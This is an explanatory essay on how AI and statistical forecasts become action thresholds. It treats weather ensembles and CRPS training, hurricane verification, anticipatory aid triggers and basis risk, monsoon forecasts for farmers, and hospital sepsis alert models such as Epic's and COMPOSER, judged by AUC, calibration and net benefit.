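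## Ensemble weather forecasts and aid released on a forecast probability

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities much more thoroughly than anyone can check the odds in Japan's earthquake advisories, because weather outcomes come daily and great earthquakes are rare. Aid agencies now trust weather forecasts enough to release money before a storm or flood arrives, when a forecast reaches a trigger they agreed on in advance.

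### From an ensemble to a probability

A weather service makes an ensemble by running its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, often with small random changes to the model. The raw probability of more than 40 mm of rain in a day is the share of runs, called members, that exceed 40 mm. If 8 out of 50 members do, the raw probability is 16%.

Small ensembles are too coarse for triggers set at low probabilities. If the true chance of heavy rain (above 40 mm) is 5%, even a perfect 50-member ensemble will have no member above 40 mm on about one such day in 13, and a forecaster who only counts members will announce 0%. The typical sampling error is about 3 percentage points with 50 members and 0.7 points with 1,000.

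Adding ensemble members doesn't remove an error that all of them share, so forecasters also correct the output using past observations. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. The simplest is quantile mapping. If a model forecasts around 4 mm of rain an hour 0.1% of the time, and real rainfall of around 6 mm an hour is equally rare, forecasters replace each forecast of 4 mm with 6 mm. But 6 mm of rain doesn't always follow a forecast of 4 mm. Another method, isotonic distributional regression, uses past cases to estimate how likely each amount of rain is after a given forecast. It assumes only that a higher forecast never makes heavy rain less likely.

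Cooper and colleagues expected this second method to work better with the ensemble's spread as well as its mean, but adding the spread made little difference. The method also did about as well with single forecasts from GraphCast, an AI model, as a separate system did with 1,000 ensemble members. The estimated chance of heavy rain never falls as the forecast amount rises, so a probability trigger built this way goes off on the same days as a trigger set at some fixed forecast amount, at least within one type of terrain and at one lead time. For everyday East African rainfall, a well-corrected point estimate can therefore do about as well as an ensemble. But these results are averages over all rainfall, and spread may matter more for the rare storms that call for aid.

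### How AI models came to produce ensembles

Developers trained early AI weather models to give a single forecast that minimised squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 60 mm of rain on one of two towns and none on the other, with equal chances for each. A model that picks one town has no error half the time and a squared error of 60² + 60² = 7,200 the other half, an average of 3,600. A model that forecasts 30 mm for both towns has a squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800 every time. Training therefore pushes the model towards forecasting 30 mm for both, an amount that neither will get. An aid trigger set at a forecast of 40 mm would never go off, although each town has a 50% chance of 60 mm.

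*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in real forecasts, which lose fine detail as they extend further ahead. Running several such models together doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting ensembles tend to have too little spread.

Developers needed a score that judges a whole distribution. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble with M members x₁, x₂ and so on, and an observed value y,

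CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the members and what happened. The second term subtracts half the average distance between members, which gives credit for spread. The table shows how three two-member ensembles score for one of the towns.

| Members | Score if 60 mm falls | Score if no rain falls | Average |
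|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 60 mm | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 and 30 mm | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 and 60 mm | 0 | 60 | 30 |

For the ensemble of 0 and 60 mm, the average distance from the outcome is 30 and the credit for spread is 120/8, or 15, which leaves a score of 15. This ensemble scores best because it matches the real odds. If the storm were certain to hit the town, two members at 60 mm would score 0, which is better than the 15 the wider ensemble would still score, so spread improves the score only when the outcome is uncertain.

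The formula penalises small ensembles, even when their members come from exactly the right distribution. That matters in training, where Lang and colleagues could run only two or four members at a time. A "fair" version removes this penalty by replacing 2M² with 2M(M − 1), but it can give a two-member ensemble a perfect score even when one member is far off. If 60 mm falls, an ensemble of 60 and 600 mm scores a perfect 0. Lang and colleagues prevented this by mixing 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one.

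Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) produced usable ensembles with a different method, diffusion. It refines random noise step by step into a plausible state of the weather, starting from new noise for each ensemble member. Lang and colleagues describe diffusion ensembles as competitive with physics-based ones on a range of probability scores. But GenCast did poorly on East African rain. Cooper and colleagues point out that it was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that represents tropical rainfall badly.

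The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also tried diffusion before Lang and colleagues trained a model directly on the CRPS. Each ensemble member gets its own random numbers, which the model learns to turn into realistic differences between forecasts. The model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times in the medium range. After ten days, its wind forecasts still showed fine detail, while those of the squared-error model had blurred. ECMWF began running an AI ensemble operationally on 1 July 2025.

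### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the center's official Atlantic track forecasts with those of the available models. Only the mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble beat the official forecasts at 12 to 72 hours, and only slightly. The gap had widened by early September 2026, when DeepMind's track forecasts were beating the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

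This record mostly measures the accuracy of a point estimate, since the mean of an ensemble is a single track. It shows that the centre of the distribution is in the right place, but gives little evidence of whether storms with a 20% forecast chance of landfall make landfall 20% of the time. Hurricane Isaias, which hit Destin, Florida, in October 2026, provided a better test, although one storm can't establish calibration. HurriLab, a weather technology company, scored several ensembles with a measure that extends the CRPS to positions on a map. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's ensembles came first, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service. The physics-based ensembles were far behind, and put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late.

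A model can also be excellent on one quantity and useless on another. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model forecast storm tracks very well but greatly underestimated intensity, which it predicted worse than a simple average of past storms did. When every ensemble member makes a storm too weak, counting the members above a damaging wind speed gives a probability that is far too low. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the single forecast, so users had reason to distrust the ensemble on storm strength that season.

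Forecasts that change sharply from one run to the next are another problem for triggers. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had the smallest errors overall but shifted back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Human forecasters give up some accuracy for this steadiness because evacuations are hard to reverse. Aid payments are hard to reverse too. If a scheme acts the first time a forecast crosses its threshold, each jump in the forecast could trigger it by accident. Requiring two forecasts in a row to cross the threshold would reduce that risk but delay action by several hours.

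*WeatherNext 3* describes a later version of Google DeepMind's models that produces hourly forecasts on a grid of about 11 km. It trains partly on satellite rainfall estimates and weather station readings. Earlier models learned only from reconstructions of past weather and inherited their biases, which hurt GenCast's forecasts in East Africa.

### Paying before the disaster

Aid agencies call this approach anticipatory action. The United Nations definition, quoted in LEAP's *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, requires a trigger, a set of activities and a source of money, all arranged in advance. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 146 activations in 54 countries in 2025. They released almost $120 million, or about $12.50 per person reached. The number of active plans rose from 154 to 262 in a year. These totals don't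 show how often the forecast hazard then occurred.

Shirin Merola of the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, explains the procedure in allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes*. Planners first decide who will monitor the forecast, who will get what and when, and how much it will cost. When the forecast reaches the trigger, WFP sends an activation notice, which releases the money.

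In October 2025, the forecast for Hurricane Melissa crossed the trigger for Haiti. The government, with support from WFP and its partners, sent warning messages to 3.5 million people and cash to nearly 50,000. The cost-loss rule supports sending messages to about 70 times as many people, because a message costs almost nothing and is worth sending even to people at fairly low risk. The official track forecast was unusually good. According to slides from NOAA, the hurricane center's parent agency, the forecast four days before landfall in Jamaica was only 11 nautical miles off. But Melissa also caused havoc in Haiti, so a trigger based only on where the centre would come ashore could have missed people who needed help.

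Cuba had two triggers for the same storm, a lower one for readiness and a higher one for action. The forecast had reached the lower trigger and was approaching the higher one when WFP started moving 280 tonnes of stored food to the east of the country. The food reached nearly 182,000 people.

WFP's figures suggest roughly where to set a trigger. Merola said that in Bangladesh in 2019, the agency acted 48 hours before a flood instead of 100 days after it, at half the cost. If early aid completely replaced later aid, the cost-loss ratio would be one half, counting only the agency's money. The ratio is lower if the calculation includes the harm that early cash prevents, such as families selling their belongings or taking children out of school. It falls further because a poor family still benefits from the cash if the flood never comes.

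Waiting for a higher probability leaves less time to act. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, call this the trade-off between confidence and lead time. They interviewed six people who work on such schemes and surveyed 28. Cyclones often leave only two or three days for action, and some aid takes longer than that to deliver. An agency can then speed up its deliveries, accept a lower probability or find a better forecast. Finding a better forecast may be getting easier. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says its model can provide an extra day of warning.

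### Yes-or-no triggers for East African rain

Many East African weather services can't afford to run detailed regional ensembles two weeks ahead. WFP, the University of Oxford, ECMWF and weather agencies in the region have developed a cheaper system. It uses a neural network to correct the rainfall forecasts in ECMWF's global ensemble towards satellite measurements. Cooper and colleagues report that it produces 1,000 members for seven lead times in under 30 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, and that local forecasters have used it for three years.

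Averaged over the region, ECMWF's raw forecasts of daily rainfall more than two or three days ahead were worse than the historical distribution for the time of year. The corrected forecasts were still better than that distribution seven days ahead, though not everywhere.

The neural network underestimates the chance of very heavy rain, and above about 80 mm a day it does so more than the raw forecast. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which puts little weight on rare events, and note that the CRPS also gives them little weight. Quantile mapping corrected the forecasts of heavy rain but made the average CRPS worse. An agency that chose the forecast with the best overall score could therefore get one that understates the risk of the floods it wants to prepare for.

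In *AI-based rainfall forecasts for Early Warnings over the Greater Horn of Africa*, Nath, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call the original model a "jack of all thresholds". They propose an extra step that calibrates the probability for the rainfall level a user cares about, such as 40 mm in a day. The user then sets the trigger probability at the cost-loss ratio. The system still produces a distribution, but the trigger gives the person who must act a yes or no.

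To check whether a trigger is worth having, Nath and colleagues compare its total expense with two others: the expense of the better of always acting or never acting, and the expense with a perfect forecast. Their measure is

value = (default expense − expense with the forecast) / (default expense − expense with a perfect forecast).

A value of 1 means the forecast is perfect, and 0 means using it is no better than ignoring it. Suppose heavy rain falls on 10 days out of 100, preparing costs $10,000 each day, and an unprepared town loses $50,000 each time heavy rain falls. Without a forecast, never preparing costs $500,000 and always preparing costs $1 million, so never preparing is the better default. A perfect forecast would cut the cost to $100,000. If a trigger goes off on 20 days and catches 8 of the 10 days with heavy rain, the town spends $200,000 on preparation and loses $100,000 on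 the two days it misses. In thousands of dollars, the value is (500 − 300) / (500 − 100), or 0.5.

Suppose a second town would lose only $20,000 in each storm. Following the same trigger would cost it $240,000, while doing nothing would cost $200,000. A yes-or-no warning issued to both towns at that trigger would therefore leave the second town worse off than no warning, so it needs a higher trigger.

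### Probabilities for 38 million farmers

It is impossible to calculate a separate trigger for each of millions of users. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would begin locally. Farmers who plant during an early wet spell can lose their crops if a dry spell follows. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the forecasts gave probabilities instead of advice.

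Like the hospital and the warehouse behind the levee, farmers should act at different probabilities, and the forecaster doesn't know their circumstances. A 30% chance that the rains will stop again may be too risky for a family that depends entirely on its crop, but acceptable for one with another income. Aitken and colleagues prove that a calibrated probability leads to better outcomes than a definite message derived from it, provided people understand the probability. They tested the wording with groups of farmers.

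A forecast can also be worse than what people already know. Farmers can see whether the rains have started, but a forecast based only on historical dates leaves this out. For an area around 18° north, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June. If it hasn't begun by 26 June, the chance is 42%. These figures imply that the monsoon begins after 26 June in about 21% of years, since 9 is about 42% of 21. A farmer who knows the local history and sees that the rains haven't started can therefore make a better estimate than the 9% forecast.

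Aitken and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that updates the historical odds as the season passes without rain, and decided not to send out any forecast that did not beat it. The AI models did not meet this standard on their own. Google's NGCM was overconfident, and even after calibration it did worse than the statistical model on some measures at longer lead times. The final system combines NGCM, ECMWF's AI model and the updated historical odds, giving each more weight at the lead times where it is most useful. It was well calibrated in tests on past seasons. At a one-week lead time, its Brier score was about 15% better than the statistical model's.

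In 2025, when the monsoon stalled unusually on its way north, the combined system's Brier score was about 20% better than that of the fixed historical odds. Those odds are an easier baseline to beat than the one Aitken and colleagues recommend. The system also beat the updated odds, but these results cover only one season.

They also warn against judging such forecasts by the next harvest. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed because of a 30% risk of drought may get a smaller crop if the drought doesn't come, and still have made the right choice. They recommend checking whether farmers changed their decisions, but this doesn't show whether farmers found the forecast useful unless they understood it correctly.

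### Bad luck and bad probabilities

When an aid scheme pays out and no disaster follows, its forecast may have been sound or faulty. In insurance, a mismatch between the help people get and the help they need is called *basis risk*, and Thompson and Gibbins distinguish two types. In Type I, the probabilities were right but the less likely outcome occurred. In Type II, the probabilities were wrong.

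If aid is released when a calibrated forecast gives a probability of exactly 75%, a quarter of activations will be in vain. Thompson and Gibbins object to calling these "false alarms", because no scheme that acts on forecasts can avoid them. An insurer or an international fund can spread the cost over many countries and years, but a village can't, because a correct payment to another village doesn't help it if its own money doesn't arrive before a flood.

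Wrong probabilities are a greater danger to the fund because they don't average out, and they are also hard to detect. Suppose a scheme's trigger is thought to mean a 75% chance of flooding, but the true chance is 50%. The chance that at least two of four activations are in vain is then 69%, but it would be 26% even if the 75% were correct. A scheme that activates once every three years would take 12 years to collect even this weak evidence.

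The African Risk Capacity, which insures African governments against drought, failed to pay out when drought struck Malawi in 2016. Thompson and Gibbins trace this partly to unsuitable data about crop planting in its model. As with the rating curve at Grand Forks, more runs of the model would not have revealed the mistake. Someone who knew what local farmers had planted might have spotted it, so Thompson and Gibbins want local experts to check such models. One of their interviewees adjusted the triggers until the scheme activated about as often as intended, instead of trusting the model's frequencies.

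Testing the forecast on past events would also help, but the interviews suggest that schemes often don't check how well it predicts the quantity their trigger uses. They tend to choose forecasts that are available and come from a reputable provider. A forecast that predicts average temperature or rainfall well may still be poor at identifying the heatwave or flood that releases the money.

### The case for a simple trigger

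Many of the practitioners wanted triggers to be simple, even if that made them less accurate. One said that when few people understand a complicated trigger and something goes wrong, "the forecast and the trigger get blamed". Another, who works on disaster insurance, said that countries' difficulty in understanding modelled losses was a bigger barrier than the extra mismatch a simpler approach might cause. A government that doesn't understand why it got no money after a disaster may leave the scheme, even if the trigger was more accurate than a simpler one.

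Fixed rules can also work faster than a committee, treat similar cases alike, and let anyone check later whether the scheme followed them. Insurers and investors also insist on objective, measurable conditions that they can write into a contract. Start Ready, a fund that pays aid agencies when forecasts reach preset levels, was able to buy reinsurance in case many disasters at once used up its money. Reinsurance would be much harder to get for a scheme that relies on case-by-case judgement.

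This is a case for simple rules more than for point estimates. "Pay when the chance of more than 40 mm of rain exceeds 30%" is as fixed and easy to state as "pay when the forecast exceeds 40 mm", and 22 of the 28 people surveyed already used probabilistic forecasts. But a probability is harder to check. Anyone with a rain gauge can see the next day how close a forecast of 40 mm was, but a single day can't show whether 30% was right. People have to trust the forecaster's record, and a community with a new scheme may not have one to consult.

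Simple triggers based on a measurement can also go wrong. Mexico had a catastrophe bond, under which investors pay a government after a severe enough disaster. The bond used central air pressure to measure a hurricane's strength. It paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and only a reduced amount after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. In both cases, unofficial readings by a storm chaser, Josh Morgerman, strongly influenced the final pressure estimate. When so much money depends on one number, an interested party could send someone to take extra readings and report only the favorable ones.

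A gradual payout reduces the effect of small errors. Suppose a bond pays $100 million if the pressure falls below 935 hectopascals and nothing otherwise. An error of two hectopascals can change the payment by the full $100 million. If the payment instead rose by $5 million for each hectopascal the pressure fell, the same error would change it by $10 million.

Triggers can be gradual too, as Cuba's were. At a low probability, staff can check supplies and reread their plans, then wait for a higher probability before evacuating people or distributing materials. Thompson and Gibbins also suggest letting a scheme cancel an activation when the forecast improves, under conditions strict enough to stop it from switching on and off repeatedly. They accept that each addition makes a scheme harder to explain, and think new schemes will usually do better without them. Their evidence is limited to what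 a small group of practitioners found difficult, and isn't enough to determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for simplicity. They recommend that forecasters, funders and the people at risk decide this together for each scheme.

For some dangers, no model produces a number that could trigger aid. The Start Fund, which is related to Start Ready, has a committee of experts decide whether to release money, and it has paid out ahead of an expected disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in migration across Costa Rica's border. The fund rotates the committee's members and makes its decisions transparent so that others can hold it to account. A committee can consider local politics or an overlapping crisis that a fixed trigger leaves out, but it may be slower and less consistent, and its members have their own biases.

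## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A hospital alert system scores every patient many times a day, whereas an aid scheme may activate once in several years. Many of these hospital systems look for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with 4% higher mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, when sepsis is easy to confuse with other illnesses.

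An alert model calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's electronic record. When the score passes a threshold, usually one the hospital chose, a nurse or doctor gets an alert. A false alert takes up a few minutes and perhaps leads to some needless antibiotics, while missing a case of sepsis can be fatal, so the cost-loss rule favours a low threshold. But the same staff get these alerts on every shift, and may stop paying attention if most are false.

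### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' records software. Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, ran in hundreds of hospitals and updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model in 2021, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

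Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of those, or 12%. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. In most of the cases the model caught, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. The other 183 patients had not received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 flagged.

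Researchers usually measure how well a model ranks patients by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model could do well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

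### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

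The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 29, 35 and 37 at the other three systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25. That would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the others. The score runs from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues note that it is "not an absolute probability". Before applying the cost-loss rule, a hospital has to check how often its own patients with a given score developed sepsis.

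The share of alerts that are right also depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. When they counted patients, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of those flagged had sepsis. When they counted each prediction separately and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were right.

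Counting by patient makes the model look better partly because it leaves out any false alerts that a patient sets off long before developing sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alert, since their stays were typically under five hours, compared with nearly a week for patients with sepsis. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences. Similarly, Wong and colleagues found that staff at their four sites would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

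These tests also leave out some of the patients who become septic soonest. In the first hour, the new model is unreliable until a blood count comes back, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. The excluded patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where they made up 30%, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only 42% of all cases.

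### Why a risk score is not a measure of confidence

If a score of 0.06 is calibrated, about six in every 100 patients with that score will develop sepsis. Since the outcome is yes or no, that probability is the whole predictive distribution. But it doesn't show how much information about the patient the score is based on.

Suppose two patients both score 0.06. One has a full set of test results and closely resembles thousands of past patients. The other has just arrived, and the software has filled in the missing results with average values. A blood test has a three in four chance of showing that this second patient's risk is 1% and a one in four chance of showing that it is 21%, which again averages 6%. If treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk, neither patient should get it yet. But the second should have the blood test, because a 21% result would justify treatment. Doctors would learn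 little from further tests on the first.

The 6% may also be wrong for the second patient. A model can be well calibrated across a hospital but badly calibrated for a type of patient that was rare in its training data. It will still produce a probability for such a patient, or for a record with a mistyped temperature, and no one can tell from the number alone that it is unreliable.

### How COMPOSER recognises unfamiliar patients

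Researchers at the University of California San Diego built COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model that can decline to give a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model assesses each patient every hour in three steps.

The first step reduces the influence of old measurements. COMPOSER multiplies each one by

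2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²t/24))),

where t is the number of hours since staff took the measurement and α is a number the model learns for each type of measurement. A new measurement has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two. Because COMPOSER expresses each measurement as a difference from the average, a lower weight moves it towards the average. A neural network then condenses the weighted measurements into a shorter list of numbers.

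The second step uses conformal prediction to test whether the patient resembles those in the training data. COMPOSER compares the list with two reference sets from that data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If the share is 5% or less in both sets, COMPOSER labels the patient *indeterminate* and gives no score. For example, if 30 of 1,000 examples in one set and 20 of 1,000 in the other were at least as unusual as the patient, the shares would be 3% and 2%, and the patient would be indeterminate. In the third step, patients whose share is above 5% in either set get a risk score between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold sets off an alert.

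Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on intensive care and emergency patients in San Diego and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. Between 14% and 25% of the hourly assessments were indeterminate. If the reference sets were random samples of past patients, the test would reject only about 5% of similar new patients. But the researchers chose examples partly for having accurate scores and few missing measurements, so COMPOSER probably also rejects many ordinary patients with sparse records.

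In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network, a reduction of about 86%. In a 20-bed unit, that is one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of one every 10 minutes. The reduction in the emergency department was 78%.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from declining to give scores, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's other features. They are also hard to reconcile with the share of alarms that were correct, which was almost the same for both models in intensive care, at 24.3% and 23.0%. With such similar shares, a model with a seventh of the false alarms should also have about a seventh of the true ones, yet COMPOSER still flagged 79% of the hours that counted as septic.

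Shashikumar and colleagues also compared COMPOSER with the Epic model then in use in San Diego. COMPOSER gave 78% fewer false alarms in intensive care. In the emergency department, the false alarm rates were almost the same, at 0.047 and 0.050 per patient per hour, but COMPOSER's alarms came earlier there, typically 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

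### What happens to indeterminate patients

Neither indeterminate nor low-risk patients trigger an alert. Unless the software displays the label, a nurse can't tell them apart and may take the lack of an alert as reassurance. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat the two groups differently.

The results suggest that withholding an alarm when COMPOSER rejects an assessment as indeterminate is usually reasonable. COMPOSER rejected about 20% of the assessments of patients without sepsis and 8% of those of patients with it. If 3% of all assessments are of patients with sepsis, then out of every 10,000 assessments COMPOSER would reject 24 of patients with sepsis and 1,940 of patients without it. The risk of sepsis among indeterminate assessments is therefore about 1.2%, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% among the other assessments that don't set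 off an alarm. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every assessment rejected during the hours that counted as septic.

But that average may hide a small group at high risk. One patient may have few test results because they look well, and another because they have just arrived. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest grouping indeterminate patients by risk score and amount of missing data, then recommending an action for each group, such as ordering more tests. This would help the second patient in the earlier example, who needed a blood test. They also suggest that hospitals track the share of indeterminate patients, since a change could mean the model needs retraining.

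A later version of COMPOSER gives borderline patients a second check. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* explains that when the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model looks for other illnesses that might explain the patient's condition. This happened only about ten times a day, which kept computing costs down. But the check is designed for patients near the threshold and would not necessarily help with patients unlike those the model was trained on.

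### The San Diego deployment

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert listed the main reasons for the score and prompted the nurse to respond. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

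In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before the launch and 9.5% after it. A statistical model that accounted for earlier trends, the season and patient mix predicted mortality of 11.4% without the alerts. On that basis, COMPOSER reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 3.5, and 22 more patients survived. Staff also completed the recommended set of treatment steps for 53% of patients, compared with a predicted 48%.

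More than half of the estimated reduction depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, or about nine patients. A rise was plausible, because the second period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But both departments switched to COMPOSER at once, so neither could serve as a control for the other. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Staff had also had months of preparation and training, which might have improved care even without the alerts.

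The study's definition of sepsis could also have lowered the recorded death rate. It included patients only if doctors ordered a blood culture and gave at least four days of antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to do this for milder cases, the recorded death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved no lives. Cases did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but the season could explain that too. Patients were about as ill at the onset of sepsis as before, which is some evidence against the idea that the alerts added milder cases.

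The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It also did not include a version of COMPOSER that scored every patient, so it can't show whether withholding scores helped.

### Evidence from randomised trials

Few sepsis alerts have gone through a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies that compared care with and without an AI tool in live use. Four reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomised. One of those three was a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. But clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis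 was easier to recognise and treat.

The randomised trials give clearer evidence that alerts speed up treatment. In a US trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The alert also went to a pharmacist. Boussina and colleagues identify it as Epic's, so a model that had done badly at Michigan seems to have helped patients elsewhere. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that in a trial in Thailand, 68% of patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care.

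The largest trial used a much simpler trigger, with no trained model or probability. In five Saudi hospitals, 45 wards switched on an alert at different, randomly assigned times. The alert went to a patient's nurse and doctor when the patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that the alerts reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days among 60,055 patients. No trial has compared this trigger with COMPOSER, which could still be better. But the result supports Taj and colleagues' conclusion that who gets an alert, and what they do about it, matters as much as how well the model ranks patients.

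Better compliance with treatment standards doesn't necessarily reduce deaths. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which a language model checked whether doctors had followed the national sepsis standard and gave them feedback. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9%, compared with 70.1% in the control group, but that there was no significant effect on 30-day mortality. The trial had only 301 patients, too few to detect anything but a very large effect on mortality.

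### Comparing triggers by net benefit

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital needs to know whether an alert at a particular threshold is worth having. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called *net benefit*:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where n is the number of patients, TP is the number of true alerts, FP is the number of false alerts and p is the threshold probability, which is the same as the cost-loss ratio. The factor p/(1 − p) is the cost of a false alert divided by the saving from a true one. At a threshold probability of 5%, for example, 19 false alerts cancel one true alert.

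Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. One trigger scores every patient and gives 40 true alerts and 200 false ones. Another issues no alerts for unfamiliar patients and gives 36 true alerts and 100 false ones. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients at three threshold probabilities.

| Trigger | p = 2% | p = 3% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alert for everybody | 40.8 | 30.9 | −44.4 |
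| Score everybody | 35.9 | 33.8 | 17.8 |
| Stay silent about unfamiliar patients | 34.0 | 32.9 | 24.9 |

Avoiding 100 false alerts is worth missing four more cases at a threshold probability of 10%, but not at 3%. At 2%, the hospital would do best to check every patient without using a model. A decision curve plots these values across a range of threshold probabilities, so hospitals that weigh false alerts and missed cases differently can use the same graph.

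The Michigan results work out to 66 cases of sepsis per 1,000 stays, with 22 true and 159 false alerts from Epic's first model. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model is better than checking everybody only if p is above 5.4%, and better than having no alerts only if p is below 12.1%. Even this range overstates the model's benefit, because it includes alerts for patients whom doctors were already treating. If only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics count as true alerts, the net benefit is negative whenever p is above 2.6%.

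Net benefit can also change which of two triggers looks better. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* tested an emergency department model that gave an alert when the estimated probability of sepsis reached 5%. The model caught 76% of cases, with about ten false alerts a day, while triage nurses caught 54%, with about six. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.76 for the nurses. But at a threshold probability of 5%, both have a net benefit of about 0.4 per 1,000 patients, because the model's extra false alerts offset the extra cases it catches. At a threshold probability of 2%, the model has a net benefit of 1.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.4 for the nurses.

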